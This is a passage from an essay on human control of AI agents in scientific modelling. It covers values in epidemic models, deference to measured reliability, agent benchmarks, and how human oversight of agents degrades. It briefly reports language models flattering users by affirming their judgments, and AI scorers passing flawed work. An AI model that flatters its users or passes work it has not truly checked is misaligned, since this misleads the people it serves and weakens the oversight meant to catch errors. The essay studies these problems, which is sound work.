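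The purpose also has to include a measure of success. *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling* (2025) evaluates a simple vaccination model under different rankings of three aims: less illness overall, a fairer distribution of illness, and a fairer distribution of vaccine side effects. The outcomes of the best strategy changed with the ranking. *Integrating ethics into infectious disease modelling* (2025) summarises research on school closures in Hong Kong in which the best policy likewise depended on the weight the modellers gave to missed school days and the cost of screening.

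So a request to "find the best policy" leaves open what would make a policy best. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), the physicist Larry Engelhardt points out that a user who makes a vague request silently hands the AI every choice the request leaves open. The meaning of "slow" in the Italian study was one such choice.

### The case for value-free science

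Many philosophers and scientists accept the value-free ideal for science. Dressel, in *Inductive risk* (2022), states it as the norm that scientists should "as much as possible" avoid significant moral and political judgments when they make genuinely scientific choices. The ideal has democratic appeal because nobody elected the modellers, and a minister who dislikes their politics should still be able to use their results.

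Defenders of the ideal reply to Rudner that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to act on it. The modeller would tell the ministry that there is a 30% chance of a 10-day infectious period, and the ministry would judge how bad each possible error would be. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of 30% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, which is the same kind of judgment. This isn't very convincing, because a modeller can give a range or show how the figure depends on her assumptions. She can also weaken the claim until no reasonable person doubts it, for instance by saying that the country needs to immunise between a third and a half of its people.

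However, a claim that is weak enough to be safe may be too weak to help. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but argues that scientists who advise policymakers have to make value judgments for practical reasons. A similar dispute concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the philosopher Gregor Betz has cited in defence of the value-free ideal. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel still has to translate its claims.

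Some value judgments are also hard for anyone to see. In *Values and evidence*, Parker and Winsberg (2017) argue that the priorities people set while developing a model can influence the conclusions they later draw from it, and that correcting for this is often infeasible. The size of this influence is disputed. In *Values and uncertainties in climate prediction, revisited* (2014), Parker argued that Winsberg, her later co-author, had exaggerated the effect of social values on uncertainty estimates in climate prediction, though she did not think her objections wholly undermined his conclusion.

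Defenders of the value-free ideal want policymakers to make the moral judgments, and the ideal does not imply that a machine should make them. This debate therefore matters less for human control than it might seem, but it does affect how much of the modelling people can delegate. If modellers can keep values out of the technical work, people could leave that work to AI and make only the final decision. People also need a say in some of the technical choices if values influence the work throughout.

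The value-free approach works well for the infectious period, since the modeller can show the minister both results. It gets harder as the uncertain choices multiply. Ten choices with two options each make 1,024 versions of the model. An agent could run them all, but no minister will read that many projections, and whoever decides which ones to show her has a good deal of influence over what she does.

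### Who should direct the work

The human direction half of Heidari and Mohseni's test divides authority between two groups. Stakeholders, by which they mean human institutions and the communities that research affects, should have authority over its goals, priorities and uses. Researchers should have authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretation. The boundary is blurred because some questions are both scientific and moral, such as how much evidence is enough when an error would do serious harm, and the two groups may have to answer them together. In the vaccine example, the ministry and the public would weigh infections against doses, epidemiologists would judge the evidence on the infectious period, and both groups would decide together when that evidence was good enough to place an order.

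*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) applies similar reasoning to research facilities that AI agents help to run. Quantitative analysis can describe much of a risk without deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The paper also warns that once someone writes a priority into a ranking rule, the rule can shape an entire research programme. If a ministry decided how to compare infections with doses during a severe outbreak and left that rule in the software, an agent could apply it to a mild outbreak years later.

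Heidari and Mohseni argue that even an AI that knew our values perfectly should advise us rather than choose for us. Such an AI would know how a country weighs infections against doses, perhaps better than the country's ministers do. They accept that scientists and funders already choose most research questions with little input from the people affected, and that an AI that aggregated the public's preferences might serve those people better. But they deny that values are fixed facts to be discovered, since communities decide what they care about partly by deliberating. They also compare the choice to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, the prediction would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens having deliberated and voted.

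If people have never thought about how many needless doses they would accept to prevent an infection, there may be no answer yet for even a perfect AI to find. An AI might still predict what they would conclude if they thought about it, and the argument for human control would then depend on the election analogy. I think the analogy holds for large public choices, such as which diseases to study or whose risk to reduce first, where people expect a say and would resent losing it even to a wise ruler. It is weaker in an emergency. If the AI's choice were certain to be right and deliberation took a month, many of the people at risk would rather get the vaccine without the delay.

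That certainty would be hard to get, though. To confirm that an AI represents a country's values accurately, someone has to compare its choices with what the country's people decide for themselves, which is possible only if those people still decide some things. Heidari and Mohseni admit that the election analogy also counts against current practice, because a committee of experts that sets priorities behind closed doors does so without an election too.

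A simulation's time step does not need public debate. Heidari and Mohseni let people delegate many routine choices, provided that people set the standards for judging the AI's proposals, can state their reasons for adopting a proposal, and keep real authority to reject it. But it is hard to tell which choices are routine. For example, the infectious period looks like an ordinary technical input, but it determines whether ten million people get vaccine.

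Douglas's exceptions suggest that people should make a modelling choice, however technical it looks, if a plausible alternative would change the decision. An agent can halve the time step, find that the results hardly change, and carry on without asking anyone. If it varies the infectious period within the range that the evidence allows and the vaccine order changes, it should pass the choice to people. Varying one choice at a time misses choices that matter only in combination, however, and the priorities that Parker and Winsberg describe may be impossible to vary after the model exists. Still, under this test the argument from deliberation applies to some technical choices and leaves most of them to whichever person or system makes them best.

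### Who answers for the result

Suppose the ministry orders too little and the epidemic grows. Someone should have to explain what went wrong and put it right. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argue that this cannot be the AI. To be morally responsible for an outcome, they say, one must have caused it, be a moral agent and have had a relevant duty. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop has caused the damage but isn't a moral agent, so people may hold the parent responsible for failing to supervise. Current AI agents can likewise cause things to happen, but Resnik and colleagues see too little evidence that they understand moral duties or have any inner motivation to follow them. They conclude that AI agents should not be authors of scientific papers, and that the scientists who use them have three duties:

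- They must oversee and manage the agents carefully, treating an agent as if it were a graduate student who will make some mistakes and need criticism.
- They must disclose what the agents contributed, along with technical details such as the system's name and version.
- They must be accountable after publication, which includes answering questions, sharing data and code, correcting errors and responding to allegations of misconduct.

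An epidemiologist whose agent assumed a 5-day infectious period would therefore have to notice the assumption, disclose that the agent made it, and correct the paper if patient studies later pointed to 10 days.

An agent may do so much of a study that no human has done enough to count as an author. Resnik and colleagues answer that people should contribute more from the beginning. Adding work only to earn authorship would be make-work, but some of the contributions they suggest, such as auditing the data or reproducing an experiment, would improve the study.

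Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, goes further and denies that scientific authors need to be answerable for their papers. He agrees that AI systems can't be answerable, but thinks that excluding them for that reason would require substantial changes to how people award authorship to each other. A statistician on a large medical paper, for example, might be unable to defend the laboratory work. One of Levy's alternatives is to hold authors responsible only for their own contributions. Resnik and colleagues insist that someone must answer for it when data turn out to be irreproducible or a flawed analysis harms public health. That seems right, but it doesn't settle who should be an author. A health ministry could leave decisions about authorship to the journals and still refuse to use a model unless a named person answers for it.

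Unlike the argument about values, the argument about responsibility depends on what AI systems are like now. It would still hold if they became much better at modelling, but perhaps not if their moral status changed. Resnik and colleagues remain open to the possibility that AI systems will one day be moral agents. Heidari and Mohseni say that if AI systems could answer for their claims as scientists do, the wider community would have to decide how to share direction with them.

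Engelhardt, who teaches computational physics, makes a stronger claim. He lists five tasks that must remain human:

1. Posing the problem, which includes deciding what is worth computing.
2. Choosing the physical model and owning its assumptions.
3. Predicting the result before running the model, without the AI's help.
4. Specifying the checks that will count as evidence that the result is correct.
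5. Taking final responsibility for what the work claims.

Engelhardt says that posing the problem, choosing and owning the model, and taking final responsibility "do not weaken as models improve", because they are part of what doing science means. He does not say this about predicting the result or specifying the checks.

Calling a task part of the meaning of science comes close to settling the matter by definition. A critic could reply that if a machine poses good problems and picks good models, it hardly matters what we call its work. Inductive risk and Parker's account of purpose give better reasons to keep people in charge of posing the problem, since both show that facts alone don't determine the answer. A person can also take responsibility for a model's assumptions when an AI system chose the model. The system might be better than any epidemiologist at seeing that a model needs a latent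 period, but an epidemiologist could still examine that choice, adopt it and answer for it.

Whether she could do so fairly depends on how much control she had. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* (2026) describes a "responsibility gap", in which heavy reliance on AI leaves no human clearly responsible when errors cause harm. Resnik and colleagues would close the gap by holding users responsible, and they consider it reckless to do research with AI without reviewing the output. But we blame the parent in the shop because they could have stopped the child. Blaming an epidemiologist for an error she had no realistic chance of catching would give the public someone to punish but would not make the next model safer.

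### Which humans

A rule that humans must direct the work doesn't specify which humans. In *Rebalancing power in infectious disease modelling* (2026), Aheto, Auzenbergs and colleagues point out that researchers in rich countries produce many of the analyses that inform disease policy in low- and middle-income countries. Models built at a distance can rest on assumptions that don't fit local conditions, and AI makes such models much easier to produce. A team in London could have an AI agent model measles in Nigeria in an afternoon, with the team approving every step. Humans would have controlled the work throughout, but they might never have spoken to anyone in Nigeria. They would also have decided, perhaps without noticing, how to weigh a Nigerian child's infection against the cost of a dose.

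The same tools could help researchers in Nigeria build their own models, but Aheto and colleagues report subscription fees between $17 and $200, which many researchers in poorer countries cannot afford. They present the Measles Analytics Hub, a network with members in more than 50 countries, as a better arrangement. The Hub requires modellers to develop any model, including one made with AI, with stakeholders from the country it describes, and its scientific co-chair is based in a country with a high burden of measles. Their paper is a case study written partly by a member of the Hub's staff, and it does not test whether models developed this way lead to better decisions.

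A modelling project can also involve the right country and still hear from few of its people. *Participatory Mathematical Modeling Approach for Policymaking* describes how Jordan modelled COVID-19 with the help of the World Health Organization. All the participants it lists are officials or specialists, including the health minister and modellers from the University of Oxford. This probably made the model more useful to the government, which had urgent decisions to make. In *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, Winsberg and Harvard raise public participation as a possible way to manage value judgments in modelling. For a vaccine order, that could mean asking people how they would weigh an infection against a needless dose, and giving the agent their answer before it recommends anything.

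## The case for letting measured reliability decide

Once people have set the question and said how they weigh an infection against a needless dose, most of the modelling is still to do, and much of it takes skill but no value judgment. If tests showed that an AI agent calibrates epidemic models more accurately than epidemiologists do, it would be hard to say what an epidemiologist's approval of each calibration adds. On this view, people should watch AI-assisted modelling closely while its reliability is unknown, and less closely as good test results accumulate.

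The fair comparison for AI is with the actual performance of human modellers. Gozzi and colleagues cite auditors who could reproduce only a small fraction of the COVID-era modelling studies they sampled.

### The track-record argument

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind this view, which philosophers first applied to human experts. If a source is reliably right more often than you are, you will be most accurate if you adopt its answers outright rather than mixing in your own opinion.

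Suppose an agent picks the better of two model structures 95% of the time, and an epidemiologist does so 80% of the time. If she overrules the agent whenever they disagree, the final choice is always hers, so it is right 80% of the time. If she overrules it in a random half of their disagreements, the final choice is right 87.5% of the time. She can improve on the agent only if she can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and if she can't, the most accurate option is to let the agent decide without a reviewer.

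Lange nevertheless rejects complete deference. Users may assume that a successful AI system has already considered everything they know. It also shows few of the signs, such as hesitation, that warn people when a human expert is out of her depth. And a doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis gives up her own reasons and gets none in return. Lange would have people treat the AI's answer as one weighty reason among others, and withhold or reconsider their deference when

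- the question lies outside the domain in which testers validated the AI;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees; or
- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the user should defer. An epidemiologist following this rule would step in if she had unpublished patient data on the infectious period, but would not routinely approve every step.

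### Computational reliabilism

Scientists faced a version of this problem long before AI agents, because even a simulation that people wrote themselves performs far more steps than anyone could follow. If believing a result required checking every step, nobody could justifiably believe a large simulation. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their position, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who gives the example of an espresso machine. A good espresso from an unreliable machine is luck, but a reliable machine that makes you a good one today will probably make you another tomorrow.

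In Goldman's theory, people can be justified without knowing that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek ask more of scientists, who must be able to give reasons for thinking that their methods work. They describe four sources of such reasons:

- Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with the world.
- Robustness analysis looks for results that several different models share.
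- A history of successes and failures shows which techniques have worked before.
- Experts supply the assumptions and judge what range of results to expect.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic. Climate science still relies on it heavily because there is too little data to validate some simulations.

Their example of robustness analysis compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into areas linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. In the second simulation, the epidemic infected a share of the population 5% to 10% larger, because the model lacked the detailed structure of contacts. The agreement is a good reason to believe the timing, provided the models don't share a mistake.

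Durán (2025) extends the account to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*. He looks for evidence of reliability in an algorithm's technical performance, in how well it incorporates scientific knowledge, and in whether scientists and others accept it after testing and debate. High accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a neural network to distinguish criminals from other people using photographs of their faces, and by Durán's account it classified about 95% of the photographs correctly. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so they concluded that the original result was sound. Durán replies that a person's face does not justify believing that she is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the network did not account for.

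Computational reliabilism therefore requires much more than a high score. People need to examine the evidence that an agent's method works for the type of problem at hand, but they no longer need to trace how it reached each result. They can do this from over the loop.

### Trusting the testers

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, doubts that reliability is enough. On the usual account, scientists can depend on work they cannot check because they trust the colleagues who did it and can hold them accountable. When part of the work happens inside an AI system that nobody can follow, no colleague understands that part well enough to deserve such trust.

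Ortmann replies in *Of opaque oracles* that dependence on AI raises no new problem of this kind. The main example is AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and whose inner workings are opaque. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on such a system without trusting it, but they need compelling empirical evidence that it is reliable in the relevant context, and trustworthy researchers who tested it properly. Trust between people still matters, but it now concerns the people who test the system, whom the public can hold to account for their tests.

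*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) adds that scientific conclusions reached by humans alone are also uncertain, because any inference from limited evidence can be wrong. It concludes that scientists can trust AI-based science without full transparency.

Ortmann's argument works well for proteins, because biologists can determine a protein's structure in the laboratory and compare it with the prediction. It is harder to apply to projections that nobody can compare with an outcome, such as the effect of closing schools that end up staying open. Testers can still check the parts of such a model, but somebody has to judge whether a model whose parts pass those checks gives good projections.

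### How much control to give up

The most ambitious version of this programme is closed-loop science, in which an AI system proposes hypotheses, designs experiments, tests the hypotheses and repeats the cycle with little human help. Zenil, Tegner and colleagues think that AI is approaching this point, in *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence*. People still curate the data, choose the settings that govern how a system learns, judge whether results are interpretable and decide what counts as a satisfactory explanation. But Zenil and colleagues expect that scientists may soon rely on strategies because they produce results, without fully understanding them. Scientists will then have to choose "how much control to relinquish" in return for faster discovery.

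Zenil and colleagues advocate largely autonomous science, but they require more than a good track record. They recommend "graded autonomy" rather than a single policy for every field. AI systems could run the whole research loop at machine speed as long as they remained tied to human priorities, to mechanisms that people can verify and to the form of understanding appropriate to each field. Zenil and colleagues also warn that training AI on AI output, and reusing that output uncritically, could amplify errors and narrow research.

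### The MorpheusAI benchmark

Morpheus is a simulator for living tissue. Each model is a single file that specifies the cell types, their behaviour and the equations, and a biologist can inspect it in a graphical program without reading code. In October 2026, Chandratre and colleagues gave AI agents 15 published studies on topics such as cell migration, cancer and regeneration. Ten described a computational model, none of them built in Morpheus. The other five reported only experiments, so the agents had to propose mechanisms themselves.

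Each agent received a paper, a short prompt naming what to reproduce, and a four-hour limit. Nobody intervened during a run. The researchers tried five sets of tools with two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna, and scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Setup | Tools | Score with GPT-6.1 Sol | Score with GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Web search and Python, no simulator | 0.55 | 0.11 |
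| Command line | Web search, Python and the simulator | 0.83–0.86 | 0.73 |
| Documentation | Simulator, Python and manual, no web search | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Skill | Command-line setup plus instructions, manual and 43 example models | 0.83–0.86 | 0.65–0.67 |
| Tool server | Skill setup plus ready-made functions for operating Morpheus | 0.83–0.86 | 0.65–0.67 |

Agents did much better when they could run the simulator, because they could then look at the output and revise the model. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the other differences in tools had no statistically detectable effect. Runs with the simulator took an average of 105 to 110 minutes and cost $3.74. Scores were almost as high for the five studies without a published model (0.83) as for the ten with one (0.86).

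In one study, the agent had to convert a three-dimensional model of developing sperm and egg cells in a worm into a form that Morpheus could handle. The simulation's cell counts were close to the published ones at every published time point it reached. But it reached a one-hour limit on computing time and stopped at about 53 hours after hatching instead of the requested 87.5.

To score the models, Chandratre and colleagues wrote three to ten pass-or-fail criteria for each study and hid them from the agents. A separate agent, running on GPT-6 Luna, decided which criteria each model met. Three of the researchers checked this scorer by marking 225 runs from an earlier round by hand. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and differed by about 0.06 on average, but they matched exactly in only 62% of runs. The scorer also made some obvious mistakes, such as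 twice passing models on a ratio that had to lie between 10 and 1,000 when the actual values were 1,756 and 2,861. The hand-marked runs used an older AI model, GPT-5.5, so they don't directly show how well the scorer judges GPT-6.1 Sol's work.

The agents worked autonomously only between the prompt and the finished model. People had chosen the studies, named the outputs to reproduce, written and weighted the criteria, and built the simulator. Other scientists had identified the questions worth asking and done the experiments.

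A high score also doesn't show that a model has the right mechanism. A test favours one mechanism over its rivals only to the extent that the rivals would have failed it:

odds after passing = odds before × (chance that the right mechanism passes ÷ chance that a wrong one passes)

Suppose a mechanism has an even chance of being right, and the right mechanism is certain to pass. Passing raises the chance that the mechanism is right from 50% to only 56% if a wrong one would pass 80% of the time, but to 95% if a wrong one would pass just 5% of the time. One criterion for the development of digits requires a pattern with four to six wavelengths across the limb bud, which more than one mechanism could produce. The prompt included instructions to preserve the mechanisms reported in the paper and to avoid shortcuts, such as putting future cells in place beforehand. These instructions help most where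 a published model exists. In the other five studies, as Chandratre and colleagues say, the agents' models represent hypotheses, which researchers can compare with alternatives before paying for a laboratory experiment. The benchmark did not include that experiment.

### Agents that model epidemics

*EpidemIQs* (Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents for epidemic modelling that goes from a question to a finished paper. The system reviews the literature, builds a model, runs simulations and analyses the results. Some of its agents review intermediate results for errors and gaps, and another inspects the simulation output. With GPT-4.1, now an old model, a study took about 20 minutes and cost $1.57. The system completed every study, but its average success rate on the tasks was 79%, so a finished paper was not necessarily correct. Users can choose a copilot mode,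 in which a person reviews the results after each phase.

EpiAgent automates building and calibrating a simulator. If a parameter that cannot be negative, such as the recovery rate, comes out negative, the system has to treat this as a sign that the model's structure needs revising. Datta and colleagues deliberately do not have it reset the value to zero.

The Epydemix Agent Framework, which Gozzi and colleagues used in the Italian vaccination study, gives the agent less freedom. The agent writes a short file describing the scenario, and the software rejects any setting outside its permitted range before running anything. Tested library code then runs the simulation, and the software saves the settings with the results so others can audit them. Gozzi and colleagues compared this arrangement with ordinary programming in 50 sessions and found that it reduced the number of steps, the agent's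 text output and the cost on most tasks. But these are measures of efficiency. A range check would probably accept an infectious period of either 5 or 10 days.

### Interpretation lags behind execution

An agent can run every analysis correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Kosmos, an AI system for scientific research, spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and reading papers before it writes its reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. The experts confirmed 79.4% of them. They could reproduce 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and found support for 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of the statements that combined the two into an interpretation were accurate.

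Those percentages correspond to 47 of 55 statements about data, 23 of 28 about the literature and 11 of 19 interpretations. With only 19 interpretations, the 95% confidence interval for their percentage is about 36% to 77%, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) independently evaluates three hypotheses from Kosmos about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. It tests whether the genes Kosmos picked predict the response better than genes picked at random.

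- Kosmos had proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly through p53, a gene that helps to control damaged cells. The data covered only four cell lines and showed a weak relationship in the opposite direction. About 76% of random gene sets gave a relationship at least as strong, so Nusrat and Nusrat rejected the hypothesis.
- Kosmos had named two genes that might predict how strongly breast cancer cells respond. One did no better than many random genes. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 with the response, which only 0.39% of random genes matched, and Nusrat and Nusrat counted this as a well-supported discovery.
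- A set of 12 genes ranked prostate cancer patients by risk better than about 98% of random sets did. But the difference in risk that it found was not unusually large, so they called the result uncertain.

Three hypotheses are too few to give a success rate, and Nusrat and Nusrat reused the data that Kosmos had analysed. The rejected hypothesis is still instructive because Kosmos had concluded too much from four cell lines, which a biologist could have seen without checking any code.

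Both studies date from late 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since, so the gap may have narrowed. The MorpheusAI benchmark is about a year newer, but it does not measure the gap because it scored only the models the agents built, not any conclusions they drew from them.

If agents remain worse at interpreting results than at computing them, that supports more oversight of interpretation than of computation. An agency could reasonably let a well-tested agent write and run code with occasional spot checks, and have an epidemiologist examine every conclusion. If later tests showed that agents interpret results as well as they compute them, people who let reliability decide would relax that check too.

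### New conditions and rare errors

A track record describes how a system performed on the cases it was tested on. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) equates the chance of forming a true belief from a model's output with the model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations". In a new epidemic, it may be unclear whether the old situations are still relevant. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It was successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgment.

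AI systems can perform well on new cases, and researchers can sometimes test whether they do. In tests, AlphaFold predicted proteins with novel folds about as accurately as other proteins, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026). John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the system, recalled at a 2026 meeting that people had expected it to fail on such proteins. Modellers could likewise test an agent on past outbreaks, but it may have read about them in training. The benchmark by Chandratre and colleagues has the same problem now that its criteria and the agents' models are public. They advise anyone repeating it to block access to that material and add studies published after the AI model's training ended.

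Rare errors are a further problem. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that a single serious error can be reason enough to stop calling a system reliable, even if it barely changes the average. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software that had worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew a different path, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the program allowed. The rocket was lost about 37 seconds after launch. Durán replies to Humphreys that such errors occur when some evidence of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. Formal verification of the software would have exposed the Ariane 5 error. This reply defends reliabilism as a theory, but in practice someone has to notice the missing evidence before the launch.

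Testing alone would take a very long time to rule out rare errors. If a system fails with probability f on each case, and the cases are independent, the chance that it handles n cases without failing is (1 − f)^n. To be 95% confident that f is below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 cases in a row without a failure. After only 15 such cases, f could still be as high as 18% at the same confidence level. Pandemics are too rare to provide 3,000 test cases, so confidence that a pandemic model rarely fails has to come partly from understanding how it could fail.

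### A test that does not rest on the system

Every reliability score depends on the scorer. An AI model from the same company as the agents scored the MorpheusAI runs, and EpiAgent uses AI modules to validate its own simulators. Such checks take little effort and catch many errors, but a scorer that shares an agent's mistaken assumption will pass work based on that assumption. Chandratre and colleagues could measure their scorer's errors only because people had also marked 225 runs.

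Durán and Formanek recognise that the methods used to establish reliability must themselves be shown to be reliable, which creates a chain of processes, and they admit that they cannot say where it ends. For an epidemic model, it ends partly in measurements, such as a study that follows patients to see how long they remain infectious. But people also have to decide which measurements would count against the model, and this becomes harder as agents improve. On four of the 15 MorpheusAI studies, GPT-6.1 Sol already met every criterion in every run that could use the simulator, so Chandratre and colleagues say that future models will need harder criteria. The people who write them will need to know enough about tissue to think of mistakes that the agents might still make.

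## Why human oversight turns into a formality

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the usual arrangement, in which a person checks an agent's work, tends to fail given how companies now build and use agents. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long spells of supervising an automated system wear down the abilities a supervisor needs. They still support human oversight, but they think hardly anyone designs the job so that a person can do it. Leonel, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, raise a similar worry about laboratories, where scientists may be present without being meaningfully engaged.

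If they are right, an epidemiologist's signature on an AI-built model may protect nobody. It may even do harm, because a minister who sees the signature will assume that somebody checked the model.

Each of the causes below removes at least one of the four things an effective overseer needs: power over the result, knowledge, self-control and the intention to do the job properly. The experiments on these causes come from outside scientific modelling. The most relevant study programmers, because a simulation is a program, and others were done in medicine and schools.

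### More models than anyone can check

In the MorpheusAI benchmark, agents with a simulator took about 108 minutes per model. At that rate, one agent running day and night could build about 93 models a week for around $350. If an expert needs a working day to check each model properly, she can check only five in a working week.

To check all 93 models, a laboratory would need 19 experts. Even at $2,000 a week each, they would cost about a hundred times as much as the agent. If one expert divided a 40-hour week equally among the models, she would have 26 minutes for each. She could instead check five at random, but if nine of the 93 contained a serious error, she would find one about every second week, and eight or nine would go undetected every week. After a few months, random checks would show the laboratory roughly how often the agent goes wrong, but they would not help someone who had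 already used an unchecked model.

A health agency that needs one projection, not 93 models a week, can run the agent as often as it likes and check only the model it is going to use, as long as it has a good reason for choosing that model. If it picks the one with the closest fit or the most convenient answer, it will favour models whose errors improve the fit or make the answer more convenient, and those errors are the hardest for a reviewer to notice.

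Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the AI company's researchers and engineers, describes the same imbalance across science. Agents have made ideas plentiful and easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. The essay is mostly about laboratory tests, where cells take time to grow however fast the agent works. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated hypotheses could simply shift the backlog to laboratory testing. It suggests using simulations to filter out weak ideas before anyone pays for an experiment. A laboratory that did this could find a use for all 93 models. However, if one of them wrongly rejected a good idea, the laboratory would probably never find out, because it would not test rejected ideas.

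Volume also affects how people review. When agents ask for permission again and again, users stop paying attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. This is a failure of self-control, since the reviewer knows what she should do but doesn't do it.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a browser game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The others used an agent that edited their code directly, and they could accept or reject its changes. About half of their review actions were clicks on "Accept All", and only 14% were file-by-file acceptances. Nearly a third were rejections or manual edits, so the students weren't completely passive. But one student rarely reviewed the changes despite knowing that this would be "detrimental in the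 long run".

Students who had accepted changes file by file later answered 78% of questions about their code correctly, compared with 62% for those who had let changes through automatically by typing another request. The comparison is rough because the groups had only seven and six students, respectively, and the first group already knew more about web programming.

### Agreeing with the machine

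A reviewer with plenty of time may still agree too easily if she sees the agent's answer before forming her own. She is then subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and to anchoring, the tendency of later judgments to stay close to a first answer.

In an experiment published in Radiology in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

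These radiologists had the information they needed in the images but often didn't act on it. An epidemiologist could make the same mistake with an infectious period. If asked for a value before she saw the model, she might say that the evidence allows anything from 5 to 10 days. But if she first sees a model that uses 5 days and fits the data well, she may treat 5 as the answer and look for reasons to keep it.

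Asking the agent to explain itself doesn't reliably help. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people rarely study explanations closely, and that an explanation can be wrong or can itself anchor the reader's judgment. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, adds that AI's apparent certainty may discourage professionals from consulting their colleagues. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did. An epidemiologist who would once have phoned a virologist about the infectious period might instead ask the agent that chose the value.

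### Losing track of the work

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a similar problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. A company automates a process because the machine controls it better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. When a computer decides faster than a person and considers more factors, nobody can check each decision as it happens, so Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

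Operators who ran a plant by hand carried a picture of its current state in their heads. Some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build one. An operator who only watches has no such picture when an alarm goes off. Watching is also difficult. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

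The half-hour limit applies mainly to someone who is supposed to watch an agent work and step in. It matters less in modelling, where a reviewer can usually stop and reread the record. But the missing picture is a problem for anyone who checks a finished model. The person who built it remembers why she chose each assumption and what went wrong along the way, while the reviewer has to work this out from the result.

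Oertel, Klünder and Hebig measured the difference this makes in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short program alone, produced another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted four errors in each of the first two programs and five in a ready-made version of the third, and asked participants to find them.

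| Program | Planted errors found | Average time spent | Share of marked errors that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Produced with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

The participants were somewhat worse at finding errors in the AI-assisted program than in their own, and much worse with the program they had never seen. A reviewer who receives a finished model from an agent is closer to the last case, because she took no part in building it. Her task is also harder than theirs, because they knew that the code contained errors and each program was only a single function.

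Reviewing an agent's changes along the way doesn't fully make up for this. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who used an agent built more accurate websites than those who used a chatbot, but they understood their code less well. The difference in understanding was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large. Even the students who accepted changes file by file scored below the chatbot group's average.

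### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who has lost track of one model can catch up by studying it for a day, but one who has lost the skill of modelling, or never had it, may look at a wrong assumption without noticing the error. She also loses some of her power over the result, because if she distrusts a model, she can only hand it back to the agent.

Bainbridge noted that former manual operators supervised the automated plants of the time, and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills. Modelling may be at the same point now, because most people who review agents' models learned by building models themselves.

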